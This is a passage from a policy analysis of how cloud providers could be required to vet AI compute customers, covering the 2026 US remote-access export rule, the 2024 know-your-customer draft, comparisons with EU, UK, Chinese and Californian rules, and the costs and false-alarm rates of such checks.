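An audit of this kind depends on the provider's own records, which a dishonest provider could falsify. Avellar and Grunewald describe a 2026 case in which US prosecutors charged three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro over an alleged scheme to smuggle AI chips to China. The men allegedly showed inspectors non-working copies of servers with false serial-number stickers, and one allegedly pretended to work for a local law firm. Auditors of cloud providers would therefore need some evidence from outside the company, such as a data centre's electricity use.

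### Hiding a job and proving facts about it

A regulator may want to know things that a provider cannot see, such as whether a customer has tested its model for dangerous abilities. Confidential computing might reveal this without exposing the model. It uses a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a chip that even the owner of the machine cannot read. The H100 and many AMD and Intel processors have one.

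On the H100, the protection starts with secret keys that Nvidia builds into the chip. When the chip starts up, it checks that its built-in software is genuine. The customer can then run its code and process its data in the protected environment. The chip can also produce a signed report on the software it is running, which an outsider can check, a process called attestation.

Normally, a government could order a cloud provider to hand over a customer's code or data, but with confidential computing, the provider may have nothing readable to hand over. The provider still knows how many chips the customer rented and for how long, so it can estimate the customer's compute use from billing records.

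The same protection could let customers prove facts about their work. If a regulator requires a particular safety test, the customer could run it in the protected environment, and the chip would sign a report identifying the test, the model and the score. The regulator would learn the score without receiving the model. Similar reports could show how much compute a training run used, or that it didn't use a prohibited dataset.

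A report from a protected computing environment covers only what happened inside it. A customer could run an approved job there and a prohibited one on other nodes, so a regulator would also want the customer to account for the rest of the compute it had rented.

Providers already sell confidential computing to keep data private, but its use for regulation is much less mature. In 2024, Heim and colleagues wrote that nobody had fully validated these methods in commercial use. In April 2026, Ansari still listed them among the mechanisms that need research and development. Proof about a frontier training run would have to cover thousands of chips and the connections between them.

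The protection can also fail. Researchers have repeatedly broken into SGX, Intel's older version of the technology, sometimes through side channels, which are unintended clues such as changes in timing or power use. If an encryption method built into the hardware becomes obsolete, the owner may have to replace the chip.

Another proposal is to repeat parts of the training. The customer saves copies of the model at intervals and records which data it used in between. An inspector reruns a few of these intervals to see whether the results match the saved copies. The inspector needs the model and data, so one suggestion is to use a separate cluster that both sides trust. Ansari considers this method no more mature than confidential computing.

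### Cutting off a customer

Providers control the hardware and the accounts, so they can easily cut off a customer at any time. They can also take milder steps, such as pausing one job or reducing the number of chips until the customer answers questions. Egan and Heim consider this an advantage over export controls on chips, since a government cannot take back a chip after a foreign company has bought it.

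Ending a rental doesn't undo the work a customer has already done. The customer may have saved a copy of its model, which it can keep developing with another provider or on its own hardware. Small jobs, such as a fine-tuning attack that takes about an hour, may finish before anyone reviews them.

Suspending a whole account is easier than blocking one model within it, because the provider doesn't need to know which model is running. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari finds that fine-tuning can remove safeguards built into a model, but that controls outside the model can survive. A provider can still suspend a customer whose model no longer refuses anything, if someone reports the harm.

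Providers may also be unwilling to act against their most valuable customers. Amazon, Google and Microsoft have invested in AI developers that rent their chips, so both sides benefit when training goes ahead. Heim and colleagues warn that such partners have unusually strong incentives to collude on false reports. They suggest a whistleblower scheme, rules to keep the companies independent, and limits on the closest partnerships. When a company trains models on its own chips, as Google does, no separate provider can check or refuse it, and a government may have to send its own inspectors.

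## What does the law require of cloud providers?

Since 19 November 2026, US export rules have limited the amount of compute that data centres outside the United States can supply to companies from China and other countries under a US arms embargo. Supplying more requires a licence, so chip suppliers and data centres now have to find out who the customers are. No federal rule appears to require similar checks on American customers.

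### American rules before November 2026

The first attempt to make cloud providers check their customers was a response to foreign hackers renting American servers, which made their attacks harder to trace. On 19 January 2021, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to write rules requiring American infrastructure-as-a-service (IaaS) providers to verify the identity of foreign customers.

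The US Commerce Department published a draft rule in January 2024. Providers would have had to collect each foreign customer's name, address, payment details and IP addresses, verify the customer's identity, and make foreign resellers do the same. They would also have had to report foreign customers who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks, a duty added by President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. Americans would have faced at least a brief check too, because providers would first have had to establish which customers were foreign.

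The draft was still a proposal in December 2024, when *Updated U.S. Export Controls on Advanced Chips Seek to Close Loopholes* (The Asia Group, 2024) suggested that Commerce might revise it by the end of the year. Commerce does not appear to have adopted it since, and Trump has revoked the 2023 order on which the reporting duty was based.

The Biden administration also tried to control where chips went. In January 2025 BIS, the Commerce bureau in charge of export controls, published its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule would have created a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips, with exceptions for some buyers and destinations, and controlled exports of the weights of some advanced closed models. BIS abandoned it on 13 May 2025, two days before it was due to take effect. The bureau told its officials not to enforce the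 rule and promised a replacement at an unspecified date, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*; the replacement took 18 months.

Meanwhile, the government opened a legal route for selling some advanced chips, including the H200, to China. Under the January 2026 rule (Federal Register, 2026), shipments of a product to China and Macau can't exceed half the amount shipped to customers in the United States, and an independent laboratory must test every shipment before it leaves the country. The buyer must also use "rigorous" know-your-customer procedures to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely. A Chinese cloud company that buys H200s under this rule therefore has a duty to the US government to vet its customers, but an American company renting out the same chips in Virginia does not. The Institute for Security and Technology's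 *A Changing Export Control Landscape* warns that the policy is ambiguous and hard to enforce.

Congress has considered a broader law, the Remote Access Security Act. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) explains that the bill would let BIS regulate foreigners' use of controlled hardware through the internet or a cloud service. The House passed it by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026. Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* lists two Republican and two Democratic senators behind the Senate version. The bill had not become law by late November 2026, and it will lapse in early January 2027 unless the Senate acts first.

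### How companies that could not buy chips rented them

Since 2022, BIS has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, and Chinese companies have looked for ways to rent them instead. CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update* gives the early example of iFlyTek, a Chinese AI company that rented access to Nvidia A100s through third parties.

Suppose a data-centre company in Malaysia, with no Chinese owners, bought a thousand H100s in 2024. It could then rent them to a company in Shenzhen, whose engineers would log in from China, upload their data and download the trained model. The Shenzhen company would get most of the benefit of owning the chips, even though they never left Malaysia.

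This business seems to have grown quickly. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand began to rank regularly among the top ten importers of AI chips, far higher than the size of their economies would suggest. The import figures don't show how much of this capacity Chinese companies rented, because some chips were probably smuggled into China and others served local customers.

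It was unclear whether such rentals broke US law. Export controls apply to goods, software and technology, and a cloud provider sends its customer none of these when it runs the customer's job. BIS had advised that selling computing capacity was outside its regulations for this reason, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). This position dates back nearly twenty years, according to Mondaq.

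However, a rule from October 2023 required a licence to send advanced chips to a third country if they were "for an entity" headquartered in China or Macau. The Malaysian company's chips were arguably "for" its customer in Shenzhen, but the rule did not expressly mention rented compute. In 2025, BIS added to the impression that renting was legal when it said it would not enforce restrictions on AI models that would have limited cloud services to China.

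BIS now says the 2023 rule has always covered some rentals. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the bureau considers chips to be "for" a Chinese company if that company is the exclusive or main remote user of a data centre, with more than 50% of the total compute. BIS advises companies that broke the rule under this interpretation to report themselves.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls the bureau's claims about past deployments "contestable". Law firms advise the companies that would have to pay any penalties, so they have a reason to stress the doubts. But the objection is strong, because data centres could rely on the bureau's own published advice.

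### The rule on remote access

The new rule, "Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors", is an interim final rule that took effect on publication, although the public can comment until 19 January 2027. BIS (2026) said in its announcement that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations had never seen this happen with a BIS rule. WilmerHale takes the announcement's wording as a sign that government departments disagreed about whether to issue the rule.

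Under the rule, a supplier needs a licence to send advanced AI chips or servers to a data centre abroad if it knows that the data centre gives, or will give, covered companies access to more than 12 million "aggregate TPP". BIS decides applications case by case.

#### The threshold in chips and FLOP

Total processing performance (TPP) is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia rates the H100 at 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives about 15,832 TPP. Aggregate TPP is the sum over a group of chips, so the number of H100s needed to pass the threshold is:

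12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 757.96, or 758 chips

That is 95 servers of eight GPUs. National Law Review calculates that 334 B200s or 223 B300s would also be enough, as would four of Nvidia's 72-chip GB300 racks.

At 40% utilisation, 758 H100s running for a year provide:

758 × 989 × 10¹² × 0.40 × 31,536,000 ≈ 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP

A covered company that stayed just below the threshold could train a model with 10²⁵ FLOP, the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk, in a little over a year, for about $32 million at Nebius's on-demand price. A frontier run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would take it about 53 years.

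The threshold is low compared with earlier rules. The AI Diffusion Rule would have let a customer receive 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence, or about 1,700 H100s. The new threshold is also well below the 2,048 H100s that AWS lets one organisation reserve without a negotiated contract. Each booking covers at most 512 H100s, so a covered company could cross the threshold with two self-service bookings abroad.

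The trigger measures capacity, not the total compute a customer uses. A company that rents 1,000 H100s for one day is over the limit, although it uses only about 3.4 × 10²² FLOP. A company that rents 700 for five years stays under the limit and can use 4.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 1,300 times as much. A capacity limit is easier to apply, because the provider's billing records show how many chips it has rented out, but it is a poor measure of what a customer can train over a long period.

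#### Covered companies and linked data centres

The rule covers companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) counts 22 of these countries, including China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and Cuba. For example, the rule covers a Chinese company's Singapore subsidiary even if all the subsidiary's staff and customers are in Singapore.

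Data centres also have to check for indirect ownership or control, to stop companies from avoiding the rule through spin-offs and restructuring. Holland & Knight reads this as extending "ultimate parent" to include control as well as ownership. On that reading, a Singapore start-up with a large Chinese investor could be hard to classify.

The rule adds up capacity across "linked data centres", whose physical or digital connections let them share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a single system. A provider therefore can't avoid the threshold by splitting a customer's chips between its own connected sites.

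The rule is less clear about whether to add up different customers' computing power. If two unrelated Chinese companies each rent 400 H100s from the same data centre, each has access to 6.3 million TPP, but together they have 12.7 million. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) finds no clear answer in the text. A cautious provider would count them together and turn the second customer away.

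BIS's reading of the 2023 rule can also apply below the new threshold of 12 million TPP. If a Chinese company rents 600 of a data centre's 1,000 H100s, it has access to only 9.5 million TPP, but BIS would treat the chips as intended for it because it uses 60% of the compute, which is above the 50% limit. If it instead rented 1,000 H100s in a data centre with 10,000, it would use only 10% of the compute but exceed the new threshold, with access to about 15.8 million TPP.

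#### Customers' customers

The rule also covers indirect access. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, it applies when a data centre's customer is not a covered company but trains or helps to train models for one, or provides models to one.

The last category could be very broad. Suppose a Japanese AI company rents 2,000 H100s in Malaysia and sells access to its model to a retailer in Shanghai. The data centre's suppliers might need a licence if they know about the sale, even though the retailer has never rented a GPU. The data centre would have to learn who buys its customer's products, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer expects this may require rewriting contracts at both levels.

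#### When a supplier "knows"

A supplier needs a licence only if it has "knowledge" of the restricted use, which in export law includes being aware that such use is highly probable. The new rule makes it risky for suppliers to ask as little as possible, which they might otherwise have been tempted to do to avoid needing a licence.

To show that it doesn't know of a prohibited use, the supplier must get information on how the data centre checks its customers, including who owns and controls them. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, BIS presumes the supplier knows of a prohibited use unless the supplier resolves the problem before the sale. Even when a sale doesn't need a licence, the supplier must tell the buyer that a later change of use could require one, as Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power*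 (2026) explains.

These duties make chip suppliers responsible for checking that cloud companies know their customers. Nvidia and the server makers can do this effectively because a data centre operator that refuses to answer may get no more chips. But most of the information comes from the operator, and a shell company with genuine documents could deceive both the operator and its supplier.

#### Chips already in place

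The rule also affects chips that a data centre bought legally years ago. If an operator starts using them to supply covered companies above the threshold, BIS treats the change of use as a transfer within the country, which needs a licence even though the chips stay in the same building. The requirement applies to whoever has the chips, even if they had no part in importing them.

Data centres that already supplied a "significant volume" of compute to covered companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if they want to continue. Applying by then isn't enough. The rule doesn't define "significant volume" for this purpose, although BIS seems to mean the 12-million threshold. WilmerHale adds that the rule doesn't identify which prohibition these licences would lift.

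A data centre with a three-year contract to supply a Chinese customer therefore has to plan for a refusal. It may have borrowed against the rent, and it would need to find a new customer for hundreds of chips at short notice, though tight supply should make that easier.

#### The exception for recommender systems

Covered companies can use any amount of compute for a "commercial recommender system", provided the data centre supplies it only for that purpose and BIS receives a report. The term covers software that only ranks, filters or suggests products, services or content, such as the system that picks the next video in a social media app. Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) notes that a system that generates new text, images or software doesn't qualify, even if it also makes recommendations.

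The exception protects a large and mostly harmless business, but it depends on what the customer runs, which an IaaS provider knows little about. Recommender systems and language models can use the same GPUs, so a Chinese social media company could rent 5,000 H100s for recommendations and use some of them at night to train a language model. The provider might notice a change in network traffic or chip use, but the customer could try to disguise the change.

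#### Five more countries that need licences

A separate part of the rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher-than-normal risk that chips will end up with prohibited users. This requirement has no 12-million threshold and applies regardless of who the data centre's customers are. For example, a Brazilian provider needs a licence for its GPUs even if it plans to rent them only to Brazilian universities.

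Buyers headquartered in the United States, or with an ultimate parent there, are exempt as long as the exporter sends BIS monthly reports listing the parties, the products and their TPP. Microsoft can therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia without this licence, while a local competitor has to apply for one. This gives American hyperscalers another advantage over local providers in these countries. It may not last, since Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer mentions recent comments by the president about restricting American companies' data centres abroad. American companies also need a licence if they supply covered companies above the threshold.

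BIS may punish countries that tolerate evasion, for example with import restrictions or further licence requirements. Malaysia had already begun to tighten its own rules. Its trade minister announced in November that data centres would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Inspectors could use those figures to check a data centre's own records.

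### What the rule leaves open

The rule's text does not cover data centres inside the United States. National Law Review explains that the rule regulates exports, re-exports and transfers within foreign countries, and installing a chip in Virginia is none of these. A Chinese company that would trigger the rule by renting 758 H100s in Malaysia may therefore be able to rent them in Virginia. Sanctions law still forbids American providers from serving people and organisations on the Treasury's lists, but most Chinese companies aren't on them.

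This gap has some justification, because American authorities can investigate a data centre in Virginia much more easily than one in Malaysia, and can order the one in Virginia to hand over records. But they would first need a reason to look, and the 2024 proposal to require identity checks on foreign customers appears to have stalled. According to the Institute for Security and Technology, the Remote Access Security Act covers foreigners' use of compute in the United States, so it could close the gap.

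A company could also divide its work among unconnected providers. If three unrelated data centres each rented it 700 H100s, it would have access to 33 million TPP without crossing the threshold at any of them. Running one job across all three at once might make them "linked", but training a model at each in turn probably would not.

#### Nationality and conduct

BIS justifies the rule on the grounds that advanced compute could speed up the development of weapons of mass destruction, enable cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or upset the military balance. But the rule applies according to the customer's nationality and the number of chips, and the only use it exempts is recommender systems. A Chinese company that wants 800 H100s to train a model to read medical scans falls under the rule, while a German company that wants 10,000 to develop cyberweapons does not, unless it has a covered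 parent or customer.

Nationality is a reasonable criterion if the aim is to slow China's development of frontier models, and it is much easier to check than intentions. It is a poor criterion for preventing crime, because a fraudster or hacker can come from any country. Most misuse also needs only a single node, which has about 1% of the threshold capacity.

#### Does BIS have the authority?

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives BIS power over exports, but whether this power covers a foreign company's cloud services is disputed. WilmerHale points out that BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it believed it needed a new law to regulate remote access. Congress has not passed that law, but BIS has issued the rule.

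BIS calls the new controls a logical extension of existing ones. This argument is most convincing for new shipments, because BIS already restricts exports based on what the buyer will do with them, and an American supplier that sends chips to Malaysia is clearly exporting. The argument is weaker when a Malaysian operator that already owns its chips signs a contract with a Chinese customer. No hardware is shipped or changes hands, so the argument depends on treating a new use as a "transfer".

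Many data centres will probably comply without waiting for a court ruling. An operator that defies BIS could lose its supply of new Nvidia chips, which would hurt its business more than losing one customer.

### How other jurisdictions compare

The EU's AI Act puts its duties on the company that develops a model. If training uses more than 10²⁵ FLOP, the developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. The Act does not require the cloud provider that rented out the chips to ask who is training what. A separate EU law, the NIS2 Directive, requires cloud providers to manage security risks and report major incidents, but not to vet the customers who rent GPUs.

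The EU's approach also misses small modifications. Under Commission guidelines from 2025, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model normally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP, that threshold is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than 200,000 times the compute used in the longest fine-tuning attack that O'Brien and colleagues tried.

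The UK has no general law on AI models. Its 2018 Network and Information Systems Regulations require cloud providers to protect their services and report serious incidents. Like NIS2, they deal with attacks on providers rather than what customers do, and they do not require providers to check customers' identities.

China requires cloud providers to identify domestic customers. Its law against telecom and online fraud, in force since December 2022, requires providers of cloud services, among other services, to obtain each user's real identity and forbids them to serve anyone who refuses. This applies to a person renting a single server as well as a company renting a cluster. The requirement helps the police find a customer after a crime, but it also makes it harder to use compute without the state's knowledge.

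#### California's vetoed bill

California came close to requiring checks on large customers of any nationality. Its legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it the following month. The bill is best known for the duties it would have placed on AI developers, but it also had a section on companies that operate computing clusters.

An operator would have needed written procedures for any customer using enough compute to train a "covered model", which at first meant one that took more than 10²⁶ FLOP and cost over $100 million. It would have had to:

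- record the customer's identity, means of payment and business purpose;
- assess whether the customer intended to train a covered model;
- log the internet addresses from which the customer connected;
- keep its records for seven years and show them to the state's attorney general on request; and
- be able to shut down promptly all the resources the customer was using to train or run models.

A customer who repeatedly used that much compute would have faced a new check each time. This resembles the scheme Egan and Heim proposed, but with no exemption for American companies.

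The bill defined a cluster as machines on a fast network with a combined peak speed of at least 10²⁰ operations per second. Reaching that speed takes about 101,000 H100 chips at 16-bit precision, or about 51,000 at 8-bit. A neocloud with 20,000 H100s would have been outside the definition, even though a customer using all of them could have reached 10²⁶ FLOP in about five months. A provider could have avoided the checks by building clusters below the threshold.

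The table compares these thresholds by number of H100s. For thresholds set in total FLOP, it gives the number of H100s that would reach that total in a year at 40% utilisation.

| Measure | Threshold | H100s | Who has the duty | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US remote access rule | 12 million aggregate TPP | 758 | Chip suppliers and data centres abroad | In force |
| AI Diffusion Rule, exemption for small orders | 26.9 million TPP a year | 1,700 | Chip exporters | Rescinded |
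| EU AI Act, systemic risk | 10²⁵ FLOP | 800 for a year | Model developers | In force |
| SB 1047, covered model | 10²⁶ FLOP and $100 million | 8,000 for a year | Developers and cluster operators | Vetoed |
| SB 1047, cluster | 10²⁰ operations per second | 51,000–101,000 | Cluster operators | Vetoed |

Newsom's main objection was that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models, whether or not anyone used them in risky settings, and could give the public a false sense of security about smaller ones. The cluster section was not the specific reason for his veto, but the frontier AI law he signed in 2025 leaves it out. An American company that rents 100,000 H100s in California therefore still faces only sanctions screening and whatever checks its provider chooses to make.

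## Can access controls stop misuse without shutting out small users?

Criminals and students can rent the same small amount of compute for jobs that look alike to the cloud provider. Checks strict enough to hinder the criminals will also burden the students, and checks that apply only to large customers will affect neither group.

### Four users of compute

A graduate student might rent eight H100s to study an open-weight model, and a start-up might rent 1,000 to train its own model. A large AI developer within a hyperscaler might use 100,000 of its parent company's chips. A criminal group might use a stolen card to rent eight H100s and fine-tune a model for fraud.

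The table shows what each user would face under three regimes. With no checks, providers ask only for what they need to get paid. The "checks for everyone" regime follows the Commerce Department's 2024 draft rule, which would in effect have covered Americans as well as foreigners. The last column follows Egan and Heim's know-your-customer (KYC) scheme and assumes a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP per customer and 40% utilisation.

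| User | No checks | Checks for everyone | Checks only above 10²⁵ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student, 8 GPUs | Needs a quota and a way to pay | Must prove identity and perhaps nationality | No check, since reaching the threshold would take 100 years |
| Start-up, 1,000 GPUs | Must show that it can pay | Must also identify its owners | Warnings after 146 and 234 days, full check by day 293 |
| Developer inside a hyperscaler, 100,000 GPUs | Nothing | Nothing, if the rule covers only customers | Nothing, if the rule covers only customers, though it passes the threshold in three days |
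| Criminal group, 8 GPUs | Starts work if the card is accepted | Also needs a false identity or someone else's account | No check, and the job can finish within a day |

Checking every customer's identity would stop criminals who have a stolen card but no matching identity. Better-prepared criminals could use false identities, shell companies or verified accounts bought on the black market, according to *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) by ITIF, a technology-policy think tank. *Comments of the Computer & Communications Industry Association* (2024), from a trade body whose members include large cloud companies, cites a presidential advisory committee's warning that the market in stolen identities would grow to meet the demand.

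Commerce also wanted to make hackers easier to trace. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) explained that attackers move quickly between rented servers, and that foreign resellers may not record who their customers are. Providers would have had to keep login times and internet addresses, which could help investigators even if the customer's name was false.

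The advisory committee concluded that identity checks would probably not reduce abuse by foreign hackers. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), which represents mostly small and medium-sized companies, also quotes the committee as saying that it had not heard of any rigorous studies of how well different methods distinguish foreign from domestic abusers. The coalition uses this lack of studies to criticise the draft, but the same lack weakens the committee's conclusion. Feldgoise and Dohmen, in *Comment on BIS Request for Comment*, accept that identity checks have limitations but still consider them an important step.

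### Why most flags would be false

Screening customers for misuse runs into the same problem as classifying their jobs: when the targets are rare, most flags are false. Suppose a provider has 50,000 customers, five of whom are malicious. Its screening flags 90% of malicious customers and 1% of honest ones. On average, it flags:

5 × 0.90 = 4.5 malicious customers

49,995 × 0.01 ≈ 500 honest customers

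Fewer than 1% of the flags are correct. If the provider closed every flagged account, it would shut out about 110 honest customers for each malicious one. Investigating the accounts instead would take about 2,000 hours at four hours each, or roughly a year's work for one employee.

Now suppose the provider screens only its 200 largest customers, one of whom is malicious. On average, it flags 0.9 malicious customers and two honest ones, so about 31% of the flags are correct. With only three cases, it can investigate each one thoroughly. But it does not screen the four malicious customers who rent only a few GPUs.

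These numbers are invented, but a provider would need a very low false-alarm rate to avoid flagging mostly honest customers. In this example, for half the flags among all 50,000 customers to be correct, the screening could wrongly flag only about one in 11,000 honest customers. Real error rates are often unknown. Ansari, for example, found no published false-alarm rate for methods that detect AI training from power use.

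A 90% detection rate is also less impressive if criminals can try again. If each new stolen identity has an independent 10% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds is:

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

A student whom the system wrongly rejects has only one identity to offer.

### What universal checks would cost

Companies and civil-society groups described the costs of universal checks in comments on the 2024 draft. Many of the companies had a financial interest in avoiding the rule, so their cost estimates may be high. Commerce's replies below come from the draft and answer an earlier round of comments.

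#### Privacy

Few documents prove that someone is an American citizen or permanent resident. The Center for Democracy & Technology (2024), a digital-rights group, lists a US passport, a green card and possibly a birth certificate. A driving licence isn't enough because foreign visitors can get one. The draft didn't say what evidence providers should accept, so the group expected many to demand these documents and keep copies in case of an audit.

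The proposed rule would have required providers to keep foreign customers' details for two years after the account closed or the customer last used it. The Global Network Initiative's *GNI Comment on BIS Proposal Regarding Infrastructure as a Service* warns that large stores of personal data attract government demands and hackers. CCIA feared that other governments would copy the rule to identify dissidents and journalists, although China had required real names for cloud services since 2022.

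Some of these risks are avoidable. The Center for Democracy & Technology asked the Commerce Department to make providers destroy Americans' documents promptly after checking them, and to have them keep less data about foreigners, for a shorter time. Auditors would then have to rely on a record that the check took place, but that seems a reasonable tradeoff for not storing thousands of passports.

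The group's legal objection was to a different part of the draft, which required providers to report foreigners who trained certain large AI models. The group argued that the Stored Communications Act generally bars providers from giving the government customer records without a subpoena, court order or warrant. A scheme could avoid this conflict by leaving the records with the provider until investigators obtain the required legal authorization. Commerce said it had tried to make the draft consistent with privacy laws, but it was responding to comments made before the group raised this objection.

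#### Compliance spending

Commerce estimated that each identity check would take 20 minutes and cost $39. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition compared this with a 2022 survey of banks, which reported costs of $500 to $4,500 per customer review. Checking 50,000 customers would cost about $2 million at Commerce's figure and $25 million to $225 million at the banks' figures. Banks' reviews are probably much more thorough than a cloud provider would need for a student, so the totals based on bank costs are likely too high.

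The coalition's stronger argument is that the system would be expensive to set up. One member estimated that a smaller company would need at least a year of engineering work and more than $1 million. At $1 million, setup would cost $1,000 per customer for a provider with 1,000 customers, but $1 per customer for a provider with a million. Universal checks would therefore give hyperscalers another advantage over small providers, which might respond by refusing small accounts.

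Large companies objected to the draft too. Microsoft had called for KYC checks on the most powerful AI computing, but it asked Commerce to remove "burdensome and ineffective" data collection (Friedman, 2024, *Microsoft argues for targeted know your customer requirements for cloud service providers*). CCIA warned that providers would have less money to detect abuse and would stop offering some free security services. The draft also covered free trials, which matter most to people without a budget.

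Commerce proposed letting providers adapt the checks to their size and risk, and exempting those with good programmes for preventing abuse. CCIA objected that the draft set no deadline for deciding on an exemption, and that the government could withdraw one at any time without notice or appeal. A company would be unwise to build a business that depends on one.

ITIF wanted clear, lasting exemptions for companies with good security and extra duties for those that neglect it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *IST Submits Comments on the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Regulation* describes work on a "consortium" approach, in which providers could qualify for exemptions through a joint programme. Small providers would benefit most from sharing the cost. If ten of them split the cost of a $1 million system, each would pay $100,000.

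#### Customers lost to other countries

Customers who dislike checks can rent elsewhere. ITIF expected law-abiding foreigners to avoid American providers because of delays and fear of government access to their data. Feldgoise and Dohmen warned that reporting rules for AI models could drive away both good and bad developers. They recommended that the Commerce Department go ahead with identity checks but wait for allies to adopt similar rules before requiring reports on AI training. If it required the reports sooner, the United States could lose business without stopping misuse.

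This argument has weakened for large customers since 2024. GPUs are scarce, so a start-up that needs 1,000 may not find another provider quickly. The November 2026 export rule also covers data centres abroad that serve large Chinese customers. But small customers can still switch providers easily, and a criminal group needs only one provider that does not check its customers.

#### Nationality and missing documents

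Some honest customers would fail the checks because their documents are hard to verify. ITIF points out that few countries have widely available electronic identification, so staff would have to check documents from many countries, in many languages, by hand. A provider may find it cheaper to refuse a student from a small country than to learn what that country's documents look like. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition warned that people under repressive governments could lose access if providers couldn't verify who they were.

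Checks on large customers can also exclude legitimate ones. Egan and Heim list possible warning signs, including a director or senior manager with a current post at a research institution in a "country of concern", and internet addresses from such a country. A start-up whose chief scientist also works at a Chinese university could match this profile without having done anything wrong. They propose that providers report such customers to the government rather than automatically refuse them, but a cautious provider might refuse them anyway.

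The November 2026 export rule could have a similar effect. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explain that data centres may have to learn about their customers' customers. A small Asian cloud company without the staff to do this could decide to turn away anyone with a Chinese connection, including customers the rule allows it to serve.

### When the provider competes with its customers

KYC checks would give cloud providers information about companies that compete with them. Under Egan and Heim's scheme, the start-up in the table would have to tell its provider who owns it and what it wants the compute for, and the provider would watch for unexpected changes in its use. If the provider were Google, it would learn the plans of a company whose model might compete with Gemini.

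Google could learn some of this without KYC. Its billing records show when a customer rents more chips, and a sudden fall in use could mean a training run has ended and a new model is coming soon. But an official duty to question customers would give Google more detail and a good excuse for collecting it.

Smaller cloud companies would face a similar problem. According to the Internet Infrastructure Coalition, resellers might have to share customers' details with the company that owns the hardware. The owner could then approach those customers directly.

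A provider could also use the checks to delay a competitor. Wilson Sonsini's *First Proposed Rules Under Biden AI Order* notes that the 2024 draft would have made providers responsible for deciding whether a customer might be training a model covered by the reporting duty, which leaves room for judgement and favouritism. If a provider blocked the start-up's 1,000 H100s for two weeks but kept charging for them, the start-up would lose two weeks and about $1.5 million in rent at Nebius's on-demand price.

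Providers might be too strict with rivals and too lenient with AI developers they have invested in. This is a prediction from their incentives, since no comparable scheme for American customers is in operation.

#### The provider's own models

The hyperscaler's in-house developer avoids all the checks in the table because it isn't a customer. A scheme that applied only to rentals would cover the start-up but not a developer with 100 times as many chips.

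Egan and Heim recognise this gap and suggest that a broader scheme could cover companies' own use of compute, though they think the US government would probably need additional legal authority for this. The gap matters less in the European Union, where the AI Act's duties apply to developers whether they rent their chips or own them.

#### Possible solutions

One solution is to have independent auditors review the provider's decisions. The 2024 draft included third-party audits, according to Slack, Duffy and colleagues in *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements*. To detect favouritism, an auditor would need to compare how the provider treats different customers. For example, if its competitors waited an average of 20 days for approval and its partners waited five, the provider would have to explain the difference.

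An auditor whom the provider chooses and pays has a reason to be lenient, so a regulator should at least approve the choice. The regulator also needs people who understand the technology. Egan and Heim warn that companies will know much more than a new government office, and recommend bringing in outside experts to keep the industry from controlling its regulator.

A second solution is to limit what the provider may do with the data. The law could restrict KYC records to a separate compliance team, forbid their use in sales or model development, and require the provider to delete them after a fixed period. An outside identity company could also examine the documents and tell the provider only whether the customer passed. This would protect the student's passport and the start-up's plans, but the provider would still see how the start-up used the chips.

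The third is to give the provider's own AI teams the same duties as outside customers. The useful duties would be to declare large training runs, record the compute they use and show the records to an outside auditor. An identity check would be pointless because the users are already known. A regulator would also need the power to order a pause, since the company has little reason to cut off its own teams.

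### Designs that keep access wide

Several designs would give honest small users easier access than universal checks do. The table shows how far each design addresses three kinds of harm, which require very different amounts of compute.

| Design | Fraud or hacking with a few GPUs | A dangerous biological model trained on hundreds of GPUs | Dangerous frontier training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiered checks | Help mainly with tracing | Yes, if a middle tier starts low enough | Yes, if they cover internal use |
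| University-sponsored accounts | Deter students from misuse but don't affect outsiders | Yes, for students, if the university limits GPUs | Not relevant |
| Reviewed public allocations | Only on public machines | Only on public machines | Only on public machines |
| Proofs through confidential computing | Little | Possibly, once the technology matures | Possibly, once the technology matures |
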